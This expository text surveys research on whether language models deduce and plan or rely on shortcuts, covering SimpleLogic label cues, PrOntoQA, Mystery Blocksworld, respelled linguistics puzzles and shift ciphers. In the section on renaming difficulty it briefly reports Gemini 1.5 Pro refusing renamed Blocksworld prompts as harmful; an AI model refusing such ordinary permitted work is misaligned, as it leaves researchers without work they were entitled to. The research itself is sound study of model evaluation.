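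A SimpleLogic problem has a list of facts, a list of if-then rules and a query. In one sample problem, the facts are that Alice is shiny, tender and lonely, and the query is whether she is dull. The answer is yes, because three of the more than 60 rules connect lonely to dull: if lonely, then tame; if tame, then friendly; if friendly, then dull. A query counts as false if the facts and rules don't prove it.

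The adjectives serve as predicates, which are statements that can be true or false. Each problem uses between 5 and 30 of them, drawn from a list of 150, and their ordinary meanings don't affect the answer. A problem has at most four times as many rules as predicates, and each rule has one to three conditions. The depth of a true query is the number of successive rule applications in its shortest proof. It is three in the example where Alice is dull, and zero when the query is already a fact. The depth of a false query is how far one must search backward from it before every possible proof has failed. Depths run from 0 to 6.

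A simple procedure called forward chaining solves every such problem. It applies each rule whose conditions are all known to be true, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until it reaches the query or nothing new follows.

Zhang and colleagues prove that BERT has the capacity to run this procedure by constructing a set of parameters that does so. The first layer turns each rule into a vector with four slots, three for the conditions and one for the conclusion. Each slot holds a signature that identifies the predicate, plus one number for its truth value. If a rule has fewer than three conditions, dummy conditions that are always true fill the spare slots.

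Each later layer performs one round of forward chaining. Attention, the mechanism by which one position in the text reads from others, matches every condition to the conclusions with the same signature and copies their truth value. The copied number is at least 0.8 if the condition has been proved and at most 0.2 if it hasn't. Three proved conditions therefore add up to at least 2.4, while two proved and one unproved add up to at most 2.2. The layer marks the conclusion as true only if the sum reaches 2.4.

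A BERT with n layers can solve any SimpleLogic problem that takes up to n − 2 steps. The standard version has 12 layers, and with the hand-built parameters it solved every problem of depth 10 or less. So in principle, a network of this size doesn't need written reasoning for any problem in SimpleLogic. The proof doesn't show whether training would find such parameters.

### Two ways to draw a problem

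Zhang and colleagues wrote two samplers that cover both small and large problems. Drawing uniformly from all possible problems would be useless, because over 99.99% of them have 30 predicates and 120 rules.

Rule-Priority first picks the numbers of predicates, facts and rules, then generates the facts, the rules and the query at random. It runs forward chaining only after that, to find out whether the query is true.

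Label-Priority first arranges the predicates in layers and gives each one a random truth value, which is its label. For every predicate above the first layer, it adds a rule whose conditions come from the layer below and have the same truth value as the conclusion, so every true predicate has a proof. It then adds random rules as distractors, leaving out any that would derive a false predicate from true ones. The true predicates in the first layer become the facts, and the query is a random predicate.

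Either sampler can produce any problem in SimpleLogic, though with different probabilities. A model that had learned forward chaining would do equally well on problems from both. Zhang and colleagues drew 80,000 problems per depth from each sampler, trained one BERT on each set, and tested each model on held-out problems from both. They trained a third model on a mixture of the two sets and tested it on LP*, a version of Label-Priority altered so that queries tend to have more alternative proofs. The table gives accuracy in percent.

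| Trained on | Tested on | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-Priority | Rule-Priority | 99.9 | 99.7 | 98.3 | 95.5 |
| Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | 99.8 | 99.3 | 90.4 | 57.3 |
| Label-Priority | Label-Priority | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
| Label-Priority | Rule-Priority | 97.3 | 53.0 | 59.5 | 69.2 |
| Both | LP* | 98.1 | 92.5 | 65.8 | 55.2 |

The second row rules out the conclusion that BERT carries out six steps of deduction without writing anything down, which a researcher with only the first row could easily have reported. The model had still learned something useful, since it got 96.0% right on the other sampler at depth 3. Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT has not learned to reason, which is fair if reasoning means following the exact procedure at every depth. The scores are also compatible with a model that follows a few steps correctly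 and guesses on longer problems.

Training on both samplers did not solve the problem. The third model scored 95.6% at depth 6 on the mixture it had trained on, but 55.2% on LP*.

In the fourth row, accuracy rises from 53.0% at depth 2 to 69.2% at depth 6, even though the deeper problems are harder, probably because the mix of labels changes. *Reasoning in Transformers* (Enström, Kjellberg and Johansson, 2024) repeated the experiment with the same dataset, and its results imply that about 35% of Rule-Priority queries are false at depth 2, compared with 76% at depth 6. Always guessing "false" at depth 6 would therefore score about 76%, more than the trained BERT's 69.2%.

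The replication found the same overall pattern, although individual scores differed. A BERT trained on Rule-Priority scored exactly 50.0% on Label-Priority at depth 6.

### Why the number of rules predicts the answer

Adding a rule to a problem can enlarge the set of provable predicates but never shrink it. Problems with many rules therefore tend to have more provable predicates, and a randomly chosen query is more likely to be true. In the Rule-Priority data, 49.9% of problems with 38 rules have a true query, compared with 92.7% of those with 80 rules. A model can count the rules, or estimate their number from the length of the text, without following any of them.

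Zhang and colleagues call such a property a statistical feature, and they found others. More facts also make a query more likely to be true. Rules with more conditions make it less likely, because such rules apply less often. They argue that features like these are inherent in logic problems and will appear in any dataset not deliberately built to avoid them. These features differ from the accidental habits of human question writers, which a more careful writer could drop.

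However, the strength of a feature's correlation with the label depends on the sampler, and sometimes its direction does too. Vompa and Tammet (2026), in *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, measured this on new problems from the same samplers, with equal numbers of true and false queries at each depth. The first two numeric columns give each feature's correlation with a true label, and the last two give the correlation after a correction described below.

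| Feature | Rule-Priority | Label-Priority | Rule-Priority, corrected | Label-Priority, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Number of facts | 0.12 | −0.17 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Rules per fact | −0.14 | 0.44 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
| Rules that conclude the query | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.13 | −0.02 |

A model that learned from Label-Priority to answer "true" when there are many rules per fact would do worse than chance if it did the same on Rule-Priority. The best single cue in Rule-Priority, the number of rules with the query as their conclusion, is almost useless in Label-Priority. These differences help explain why accuracy can collapse when only the sampler changes.

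### Balancing one feature, and then several

Zhang and colleagues built a balanced version of Rule-Priority to test whether BERT was using the number of rules. They discarded problems until, for each number of rules up to 80, half the queries were true. They also kept the proportions of small and large problems unchanged, because otherwise hardly any large ones would have remained.

Balancing the labels takes a lot of computation. Suppose a share p of the problems with a given feature value have the more common label. The researcher can keep all the problems with the rarer label and an equal number of the others, which is a fraction 2(1 − p) of the total. To preserve the proportions between groups, the researcher must cut every other group to the same fraction, and so has to generate at least 1/(2(1 − p)) times as many problems as the final dataset needs. Balancing the labels for problems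 with up to 80 rules took 5.6 million problems, ten times the usual number, and 20 hours on a 40-core machine. Zhang and colleagues estimate that going up to 110 rules would have taken more than a hundred times the usual number.

BERT trained on ordinary Rule-Priority problems scored 95.5% on ordinary problems at depth 6 but only 88.3% on balanced ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute the whole drop to the model's use of the number of rules. Part of it may instead arise because the balanced problems are apparently a little harder for any model. The model trained on balanced problems also scored lower on them (94.4%) than on ordinary ones (97.0%). The shortcut would then account for only 4 or 5 points of the drop.

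Balancing also raised the model's accuracy on the other sampler, Label-Priority, from 57.3% to 68.1% at depth 6, and from 50.0% to 57.2% in the replication by Enström and colleagues. These scores are still far below the 94% or more that the models reached on their own training distributions, so the number of rules was only one of several shortcuts.

Removing several features together is much harder because they reinforce one another. Among Rule-Priority problems with 15 facts, 90.8% of queries are true. The share rises to 97.5% if the average rule length also lies in a certain narrow range, and to 99.1% if there are also exactly 58 rules. By the formula above, balancing these three groups takes at least 5.5, 20 and 56 times as many problems. Each figure covers a single combination of values, and others may be worse. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all such features jointly is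 infeasible, and add that some may be too complicated to name.

The objection above applies to discarding problems, but a researcher can edit them instead. Vompa and Tammet make a near-copy of each problem with the opposite label. To make a true query false, their program might delete a rule that the proof needs and add a useless rule with the same conclusion, so that the counts hardly change. To make a false query true, it adds a rule that completes a proof and removes another rule that concludes the query. Preparing these copies for a whole training run took about 12 hours on 20 processor cores. The corrected columns of the table show that most correlations fell close to zero, for several features at once.

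The edited copies have the opposite correlations to the originals, so the two cancel out. But low correlations rule out only simple, linear uses of these features. Vompa and Tammet point out that a model could learn to tell originals from copies and then apply a different shortcut to each.

Vompa and Tammet also found that the way earlier work balanced depth between true and false queries can reveal the label. Earlier work measured the depth of false queries by backward search, which leaves most of them in problems where forward chaining stops after very few rounds. True queries of the same nominal depth need several rounds by definition. A model could guess the label from how much follows from the facts, without checking whether the query does. Vompa and Tammet fixed this by measuring the depth of a false query as the number of rounds of forward chaining until nothing new follows.

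### Does writing out the proof remove the shortcut?

In 2024, Enström and colleagues tested whether a model that writes out its proof still uses the number of rules to guess the label. They trained one version of BART, a small text-generating model, to write a complete proof followed by a verdict. After training on Label-Priority, it scored 76.5% on Rule-Priority problems at depth 6, apparently better than BERT. But it recognized only 3% of the true queries. It had learned to answer "false" to almost every deep problem, and "false" was the correct answer for 76% of them.

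A second version produced its proof one step at a time. A conventional program checked each step, added its conclusion to the problem and passed the updated problem back to the model. This system scored above 99.8% overall for every combination of training and test sampler. The result doesn't isolate the effect of writing, because the program kept track of what had been proved and rejected rules that did not apply, so the model only had to find the next usable rule. Splitting the proofs into steps had also produced almost four million training examples.

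Vompa and Tammet's experiments allow a cleaner comparison, because they tested the same kind of network with and without written steps. They trained small eight-layer networks from scratch on Rule-Priority problems of depth 6 or less and tested them on Label-Priority, where guessing gives 50%. With ordinary training, the networks scored 56.8% without written steps and 81.1% with them. On its own, this gap might suggest that the networks need the written steps.

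They then trained a single network on both direct answers and written proofs, let it use the whole problem text when processing each part, and added the near-copies with opposite labels to its training data. Accuracy rose to 85.7% without written steps and 97.4% with them. The gap halved on the same test problems, so much of the apparent need for written reasoning came from how the network had been trained.

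In a separate comparison with equal numbers of training examples, the near-copies raised accuracy from 76.9% to 85.1% without written steps, but only from 91.4% to 93.7% with written steps. This fits the idea that shortcuts do more harm when the model must answer immediately. But in networks that had not trained on written proofs, the near-copies lowered accuracy without written steps by an average of 27.5 points on Rule-Priority itself. Vompa and Tammet suggest that without the shortcuts these networks had no usable signal to learn from.

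Networks with up to 128 layers did about as well without written steps as with them on problems no deeper than those in training. On deeper problems, written steps still helped a great deal. At depths 7 to 12, the eight-layer network scored 62.7% without them and 87.1% with them. Whether deduction needs written reasoning therefore depends on the network, its training and the depth of the problems.

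### What this implies for large pretrained models

The BERT results may not apply to large pretrained models. BERT is small, and Zhang and colleagues trained it on hundreds of thousands of labeled problems from a single sampler, which rewards any cue that predicts the label. A large pretrained model that sees a SimpleLogic problem in a prompt has had no comparable opportunity to learn that problems with 80 rules are usually labeled "true". Its failures may have a different cause, and the BERT results don't show that its successes depend on the same cues. *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* claims that its result extends naturally to other neural models, but its experiments cover only BERT.

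The reply is sound only for models that have not been trained on such problems. Developers now use generated logic problems for reinforcement learning, which again rewards correct labels. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) studied this kind of training in a controlled setting. For deduction, the gains partly carried over to problem settings outside the training mix, where they were about 50% to 70% as large as inside it. For abduction, which means inferring an explanation from its consequences, models got worse outside the mix.

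Other recent work with smaller models finds similarly uneven generalization. In *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025), models had to find truth values that satisfy a logical formula. The researchers removed certain patterns from the training data but kept the distribution of outputs the same, so that the removal would not introduce a new cue. The models handled most unseen patterns, but standard transformers, the type of network behind current language models, failed on unseen patterns in which "not" applied to another logical operator. *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning* (2025), which used syllogisms with made-up words, found that models trained only on complex inferences did much worse on the simple inferences that make up the complex ones, which suggests that the models were not solving complex problems by chaining simple steps.

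*Beyond Statistical Learning* (2025) notes that newer models often fix reported failures, but it is unclear whether the improvement is fundamental or limited to the published problems. Vompa and Tammet provide some direct evidence from pretrained open models of about 30 billion parameters. They gave each model one worked example and asked for either a full proof or only the answer. Alibaba's Qwen 3 (2025) stayed above 90% accuracy on both samplers when it wrote out its steps. Without written steps, the models fell to about 50% on Label-Priority from depth 2 onward. They did better on Rule-Priority but were still below 70% beyond depth 2.

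The difference between the samplers could mean that pretrained models also use cues. In Rule-Priority problems, the number of rules that conclude the query is a fairly good cue, and a model might use it without special training because a predicate that many rules lead to looks more provable. This cue is almost absent from Label-Priority problems. Alternatively, Rule-Priority problems may be easier to solve without written reasoning. Removing the cue from the problems would help to decide between these explanations.

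*JustLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a newer generated benchmark, also leaks information about its labels, which affects scores even for models from 2026. It combines seven forms of argument with randomly chosen everyday sentences, and models must decide whether a statement is true, false or uncertain given the premises. The researchers tested models with the premises hidden and found that outside knowledge gave no substantial advantage on these problems. On LogiQA 2.0, an older set of exam questions, models reached 52.1% without the premises, against 25% for guessing.

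However, hiding the premises cannot reveal a cue that depends on how the statement relates to them. To make an "uncertain" problem, the JustLogic generator picks a statement that does not occur in the argument, so a solver can answer "uncertain" whenever the statement is missing from the premises, without following the argument. The generator also negates only 30% of its conclusions. When the statement does occur in the premises, answering "true" if it is affirmative and "false" if it is negated should therefore be right about 70% of the time. If the three answers are equally common, these two rules together score about 80%.

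GPT-5.5 scored 88.8% on the benchmark, and the 18 human participants averaged 73.0%. GPT-5.5's score is less than 9 points above 80%, so it is weaker evidence of deduction than a comparison with the 33% chance level suggests. GPT-5.5 may well have solved the problems properly, but we cannot tell from the score alone.

### Choosing a second sampler

New problems from the same sampler would not have exposed any of these shortcuts, just as new seeds leave the leak in the ten-label task unchanged. A second sampler can expose them if its statistics differ from the first's. The researcher can check this in advance by computing how strongly simple features correlate with the label under each sampler. Rule-Priority and Label-Priority together are useful for exposing a model that relies on the number of rules per fact, because that feature's correlation with the label changes sign between them. They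 are a weaker test for reliance on the number of rules, because its correlation has the same sign under both.

Equal accuracy on two samplers doesn't prove that a model reasons, because the BERT trained on both did well on both but failed on LP*. The second sampler should therefore be one the model has not trained on. Testing the same model with written steps on both samplers helps show whether one is harder. If half the queries at each depth are true and half are false, a model that knows only the depth can guess with only 50% accuracy.

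The results for Qwen 3 come close to this design. With written steps, the model scored above 90% on both samplers, so Label-Priority problems are probably not beyond its ability. Without them, it scored near 50% on Label-Priority. That score is better evidence of what the model can do without writing out steps than its higher score on Rule-Priority, where a cue may have helped. However, the result comes from one prompt that asked the model not to show its work, and Vompa and Tammet's results with their own networks suggest that different training can raise this kind of score considerably.

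## Invented words and renamed actions

The shortcuts in SimpleLogic came from how the samplers drew problems. A large pretrained model can also skip the intended steps by using what it learned about a problem's words during pretraining. Given a paragraph of rules about cats, carnivores and mammals, it can answer that a cat is a mammal without using the rules. Researchers prevent this by replacing the names and leaving the rest of the problem unchanged.

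The replacement has to be one-to-one, so that two different names never become the same. A valid proof or plan for the original problem then stays valid for the renamed one if its names are changed in the same way, and the reverse also holds. A program that uses only the problem's structure does equally well on both versions. If a language model does worse on the renamed version, the names affected its performance, but we can't tell how from this result alone.

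### Cats, wumpuses and false categories

In *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, Saparov and He (2022) built PrOntoQA, which generates deduction problems about categories. It first creates a category tree, which they restrict to a single chain of 3 to 10 categories, and gives some categories a property. It then places a named individual in a random category and walks up the chain, one rule at a time, until the proof has the required length. A simple grammar turns the chain into sentences and the proof into a true-or-false query with a worked chain of thought. Half of the queries state the opposite of what the proof shows, so their answer is "false".

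The generator can name categories in three ways. Invented categories have names such as "wumpus". True categories come from three real taxonomies that Saparov and He wrote by hand. False categories use real names in a random order, which can produce rules such as "All mammals are cats". The first column of examples below adapts a problem from the paper, and the other two are made up in the same style.

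| | True categories | Invented categories | False categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rule | Every cat is a carnivore | Every wumpus is a tumpus | Every mammal is a cat |
| Second rule | Every carnivore is not herbivorous | Every tumpus is not herbivorous | Every cat is not herbivorous |
| Unneeded rule | Every carnivore is a mammal | Every tumpus is a yumpus | Every cat is a snake |
| Fact | Fae is a cat | Fae is a wumpus | Fae is a mammal |
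| Query | Fae is not herbivorous | Fae is not herbivorous | Fae is not herbivorous |

The answer is "true" in each case and follows from the same two rules. A model can get the first one right using stored facts about cats, but it has no stored facts about wumpuses.

Saparov and He tested GPT-3 and InstructGPT, OpenAI's models of the time, on 400 problems per setting, with eight solved examples and their written proofs in each prompt. Only the largest InstructGPT model did better than chance. With invented categories, it handled one-step and three-step proofs well. On five-step proofs whose rules appeared in reverse order, it wrote a valid proof for 54.5% of the problems. The model was still doing some deduction on these, since guessing would rarely produce a complete valid proof. Saparov and He describe the result as chance level, which would be right for a true-or-false label but not for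 a written proof.

Accuracy was slightly lower with false categories than with invented ones. It was much higher with true categories, and did not fall when the number of steps rose from three to five, because the model used what it already knew to skip some of them. A researcher who tested only true categories would have overestimated how well the model could follow a chain of rules, and might have concluded that it could do several steps without writing them down.

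The sentences in PrOntoQA are simple enough for a program to translate each written step back into logic and check it. On five-step problems with invented categories, 93.2% of the steps followed correctly from a single rule, and 5.9% were invalid. The first departure from the correct proof was usually a valid step that did not lead to the answer. In one problem, the model had to decide whether Alex, a zumpus, is hot. It correctly worked out that Alex is a dumpus, and one of the rules was that dumpuses are not hot. But the model did not use that rule and moved on to the next category in the chain. It later made up a rule, returned to zumpus and answered "true".

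These results are for models from 2022. Qwen 3 scored above 90% on SimpleLogic when it wrote out its steps, which suggests that newer models would handle proofs this short easily.

### Blocksworld with the names changed

Planning researchers used renaming long before language models. In 1998, Drew McDermott introduced disguised problems into the International Planning Competition to check that the competing programs didn't depend on knowledge of particular domains. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a hand moves blocks one at a time between a table and stacks. The solver must list the moves that lead from a starting arrangement to a goal.

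The renamed version is called Mystery Blocksworld. The table shows only part of one action, which also requires that nothing is on top of the block and ends with the hand holding the block.

| | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| Action | pickup | attack |
| Must be true before | the block is "ontable", and "handempty" holds | the object is "planet", and "harmony" holds |
| No longer true after | "ontable" and "handempty" | "planet" and "harmony" |

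The prompt defines every action, so a solver doesn't need to know how the words "attack" and "harmony" are related. A second version uses random strings of letters and digits instead of misleading words. The test set has 600 problems with three to five blocks and is part of a larger collection called PlanBench. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) later tested newer models, including o1-preview, on the same problems. OpenAI's o1-preview was one of the first models the company trained to reason at length before answering. The scores below are percentages from prompts without a solved example.

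| Model | Plain names | Misleading words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 35.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 35.5 | 0.0 | not reported |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 62.7 | 0.8 | not reported |
| o1-mini (2024) | 56.7 | 19.2 | not reported |
| o1-preview (2024) | 97.8 | 52.8 | 37.3 |

Valmeekam and his coauthors concluded in 2023 that the successes with plain names probably came from pattern matching, because a model that reasons should still succeed when the names change. GPT-4's score dropped so much that it must have depended partly on the names. But o1-preview also lost 45 points, while solving over half of the problems that every earlier model had failed. If any drop indicates pattern matching, o1-preview was matching patterns too, yet it could clearly do much of the task without the familiar names.

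Plain Blocksworld at this size is now too easy to be informative. *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (2025) reports scores at or near 100% for GPT 6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro when the prompt describes the problem in PDDL, a formal language for planning. Comparing recent models on plain and renamed tasks therefore requires harder problems. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 45 new tasks in each of eight planning domains, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. They then replaced every name with a random string. The table shows how many tasks each model solved.

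| Model | All 360 tasks, plain | All 360 tasks, renamed | 45 Blocksworld tasks, plain | 45 Blocksworld tasks, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |

The loss from renaming, across all tasks, is 41% for DeepSeek-R1 and 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the renamed tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro came within three tasks of Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program that won a track of the 2023 planning competition. The 2023 finding that models fail almost completely on renamed tasks is therefore out of date, although most models still do somewhat better with meaningful names.

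### Does renaming add difficulty of its own?

Renaming could lower the score of even a model that had never seen Blocksworld, so a drop does not necessarily mean that the model had been recalling anything. Random strings split into awkward tokens, make the prompt longer and are harder to copy correctly. Words like "feast" and "attack" have meanings that the model must ignore. People might also do worse on the renamed version. In the 2023 work, 39 of 50 participants solved a plain Blocksworld problem, but none were given the renamed one.

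Misleading meanings probably don't cause most of the added difficulty. If they did, random strings should have been easier than misleading words, but they were harder for both GPT-4 and o1-preview. The prompt format also changed for o1-preview. In PrOntoQA, categories that contradicted real-world knowledge were only slightly harder than invented ones.

Unfamiliar names do seem to cause some mistakes directly. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed the predicates in Blocksworld (the terms that describe its states) a few at a time. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with none renamed to 40.0% with all renamed. The additional failures were malformed actions and actions whose conditions were not met. Malformed actions look more like trouble with the new vocabulary than the loss of a memorized plan, so at least part of this drop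 supports the objection.

Valmeekam and colleagues tried to remove the difficulty by telling GPT-4 how to translate the renamed terms back. A model that could both translate and plan should have recovered most of its score on the plain version, but GPT-4 reached only 10%. This is fairly good evidence that GPT-4 could not do both together, but weaker evidence that it could not plan at all, because translating every fact and action is extra work and one mistake ruins the plan.

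*Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) provides clearer evidence of dependence on stored patterns. Its planner, a language model trained on ordinary planning problems, produced no valid plans for a renamed Blocksworld. It tended to use the original Blocksworld actions instead of the renamed ones, even when the prompt supplied the first renamed action as a hint. Difficulty with strange tokens wouldn't explain why it used the old names. However, a model trained on a narrow set of problems is more likely to do this than a general one.

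Some failures on renamed problems have nothing to do with planning. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused the Mystery Blocksworld prompts as harmful. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote many more reasoning tokens on renamed tasks and sometimes reached its 65,536-token limit. Researchers should count refusals and cut-off answers separately so that they aren't mistaken for failures to reason.

### Linguistics puzzles in altered spelling

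Comparing models with people can help separate the difficulty of the new names from the loss of stored knowledge. *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison using 82 puzzles from the United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. A typical puzzle gives words or sentences in an unfamiliar language with English translations, and the solver has to work out the rules and translate new examples. A model that already knows the language can skip working out the rules, so the researchers changed the spelling of every puzzle and removed the name of the language.

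Replacing letters at random would have made some puzzles unsolvable. In one puzzle, the Turkish suffix for "without" depends on the last vowel of the word before it:

| Form of the suffix | Vowels it follows |
|---|---|
| -sız | a, ı |
| -siz | e, i |
| -suz | o, u |
| -süz | ö, ü |

The vowels in each pair sound alike in the relevant way, which helps a solver see the rule. If e and i ended up in different pairs, the pattern would be much harder to find. The researchers therefore wrote rules for each puzzle by hand. In this one, whole pairs can trade places, but their vowels must stay together. Other rules keep letter combinations such as "sh" together and leave borrowed words and names of people unchanged. A program then used these rules to generate up to six respelled versions of each puzzle.

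Two team members with Olympiad experience checked every puzzle. Two International Linguistics Olympiad medalists from outside the project then examined a sample and confirmed that the same reasoning still solved the puzzles. Both medalists said they found the new spellings disorienting because they knew the originals.

Khouja and colleagues also ran a randomized trial in which 172 people each received one of six fairly easy puzzles, in either its original or its altered spelling. Scores averaged 21.7% on the originals and 16.0% on the altered versions. The 5.7-point drop was barely significant (p = 0.041 in one test and 0.059 in another). Random guessing would have scored about 9%, so most participants were struggling with either version. The trial still supports the objection, because hardly any participants could have known languages such as Warlpiri or Kabyle, yet the new spelling seems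 to have lowered their scores by a few points.

On the same six puzzles, language models lost an average of 12.8 points in one analysis and 8.6 in another, more than people lost. But the models trained to reason at length lost only about as much as people did. For those models on these puzzles, unfamiliar spelling could account for the whole drop, so the drop is not evidence of stored knowledge.

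Across all 82 puzzles, the best models fell from about 59% to 48% when the spelling was altered, and other tests suggest that this was partly because they could make less use of their knowledge of the languages. When the researchers removed the information needed to solve the puzzles, GPT-4o still answered 8% of the original questions correctly, partly by translating directly into languages such as Welsh, but only 2% with altered spelling. Drops were also especially large for widely spoken languages such as Japanese and Italian, which would be less expected if the new spelling were simply hard to read. Five puzzles that were not yet online showed a similar drop, so the models were probably relying on knowledge of the languages more than on memorized solutions.

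The researchers also tested whether unusual tokens explained the drop, using Aya-23-35B, an older multilingual model. They put a dash between all the letters, which forces the model to process each letter separately, and found that this didn't improve its scores. They take this as a sign that tokens are not the problem, but their numbers allow another explanation. The dashes alone lowered the score on the original puzzles from 8.7% to 5.1%, and new spelling alone lowered it to 5.0%, so breaking up the familiar tokens was enough to cause a drop of about the same size. The dashes may have made the text harder to read or kept the model from using what it knew about the language, and the scores are too low to tell which.

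### Shortcuts that survive renaming

Renaming stops a model from using stored answers, but it doesn't remove structural shortcuts like the rule counts in SimpleLogic. Saparov and He found such a shortcut in their own generator. Without a countermeasure, InstructGPT could predict the labels almost perfectly. In the table about Fae, only one rule mentions "herbivorous", and it contains the word "not". A model can answer from that rule alone, whether the rule uses a real word like "carnivore" or an invented one like "tumpus".

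PrOntoQA problems therefore include a distractor, such as "Every zumpus is herbivorous", that gives the opposite property to an unrelated category. This makes the original shortcut useless but creates a subtler one. The unrelated category appears in no other rule, while the category that has the queried property also appears in a rule linking it to the rest of the chain. A solver could find the two rules about "herbivorous", discard the one whose category occurs only once, and read the answer from the other. The mistakes made by the 2022 models suggest that the models didn't use this shortcut, but training on many of these problems would reward it.

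A model can also recognize a familiar problem from its structure. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly identified Blocksworld and three other renamed domains in its written reasoning, and the researchers warn that earlier exposure may have helped it there. It never identified the other four. Recognition seems to have helped little, since the model solved seven fewer renamed than plain tasks in both groups of domains (97 instead of 104, and 134 instead of 141). But a model that recognizes Blocksworld can avoid most of the search the task seems to require by using the standard method of putting every block on the table and then building the goal from the bottom up.

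Renaming can also change what a researcher concludes about the need for written reasoning. On plain Blocksworld, GPT-4o solved 35.5% of the problems without a long chain of thought, which suggests that many of them don't need one. After renaming, it solved none, while o1-preview solved 52.8%. This would make sense if GPT-4o's earlier successes depended on familiar words and the renamed problems do need written reasoning, but the two models also differ in their training. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro still does well on disguised problems of this kind, and that it uses a roughly constant number of tokens for each step in its reasoning. That suggests the model uses the written steps, but not that it would fail without them.

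Planning tasks make it hard to test whether a model needs its written reasoning, because the answer is itself a list of steps, as in the Tower of Hanoi. A question with a one-word answer, such as which block is under the red one after eight given moves, would properly measure accuracy without chain of thought.

Khouja and colleagues tested one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning on altered linguistics puzzles, which have short answers. It scored 44% with it on and 30% with it off. GPT-4o scored 2% without the necessary information, which suggests that guessing and stored knowledge contribute little to such scores. Claude therefore seems to have solved a fair share of the puzzles without written reasoning, unless it included some of its analysis in the answer itself.

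## Rare and held-out parameter values: ciphers and multiplication

A researcher can change a number in a problem, such as the shift in a cipher or the number of digits in a multiplication, instead of renaming the problem's parts. A model that follows a general procedure should do worse only when the new value takes more work, while one that relies on familiarity should do worse whenever the value is rare in its training data, even if the problem is easy. To tell the two apart, researchers need a value that is common but takes more work, or one that is rare but easy.

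### Decoding a word by hand

A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, wrapping from Z back to A. To decode "FDW", which was encoded with a shift of 3, a solver moves each letter back three places.

| Encoded letter | Its place in the alphabet | Three places back | Decoded letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 6 | 3 | C |
| D | 4 | 1 | A |
| W | 23 | 20 | T |

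With a shift of 23, "CAT" becomes "ZXQ". A solver can decode it by moving each letter back 23 places or forward three, because the alphabet wraps around after 26 letters. Decoding a letter with shift k therefore takes at least min(k, 26 − k) one-place moves, and a shift of 13 requires the most.

Shift 13 is also by far the most common in web text, where people use it under the name rot-13 to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) estimated how often each shift occurs in C4, a large public collection of web pages. Shift 13 is the only one that is both common and laborious. Shifts 1 and 3 are fairly common too, because tutorials use them as examples, but they are easy, so high accuracy on them could come from either their frequency or their ease.

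### Three influences on accuracy

Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B on decoding single words at all 25 shifts. They built each seven-letter string from one three-letter token and one four-letter token, so that length and tokenization would not affect the comparison. They sorted the strings into five groups by probability, as estimated by GPT-2. The most probable group included "mariner" and "paywall", and the least probable included "xcbrouw". GPT-4 had to decode 100 words from each group at every shift.

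Each prompt contained one solved example. The simplest version gave only the encoded word and its answer. Another showed the example decoded one letter per line, and a third showed each letter being turned into a number, reduced by the shift and turned back into a letter. A fourth version replaced the letters with a sequence of numbers and kept the same calculation.

Without written steps, GPT-4 got nothing right for most shift values. Writing one letter per line raised its average accuracy to 32%. It was almost perfect on the number sequences, so it could do the arithmetic that the cipher requires, and its mistakes must have had more to do with the letters.

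Three factors affected GPT-4's accuracy when it wrote out the letters:

- **The amount of work.** Accuracy fell as the shift rose from 1 to 12 and recovered toward 25, as expected if the model takes the shorter way around the alphabet and each move can go wrong. At shifts of 20 to 23, many of the wrong letters were ones that GPT-4 would have reached by moving the right number of places in the wrong direction.
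- **The frequency of the shift.** Accuracy jumped at 13, although that shift takes the most moves.
- **The probability of the answer.** At shift 13, GPT-4 decoded 70% of the most probable words and only 26% of the least probable.

All three factors were highly significant in a logistic regression, which estimates each factor's separate effect on the chance of a correct answer. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar trends. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that written reasoning in these models was a noisy version of real reasoning, influenced by memorization and by how plausible the answer looked.

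The evidence for memorization comes mainly from shift 13, where moving 13 places forward gives the same letter as moving 13 places back. A model that confuses the two directions therefore still gets the right answer, and part of the jump in accuracy may come from this rather than from familiarity.

### Right answers after wrong letters

Prabhakar and colleagues also compared the letters GPT-4 wrote in its steps with its final answer. The table gives the number of words out of 100 in each category. The letters count as right only if all seven are right.

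| Shift and words | Letters right, answer right | Letters right, answer wrong | Letters wrong, answer right | Letters wrong, answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, most probable | 19 | 7 | 34 | 40 |
| 4, least probable | 7 | 14 | 1 | 78 |
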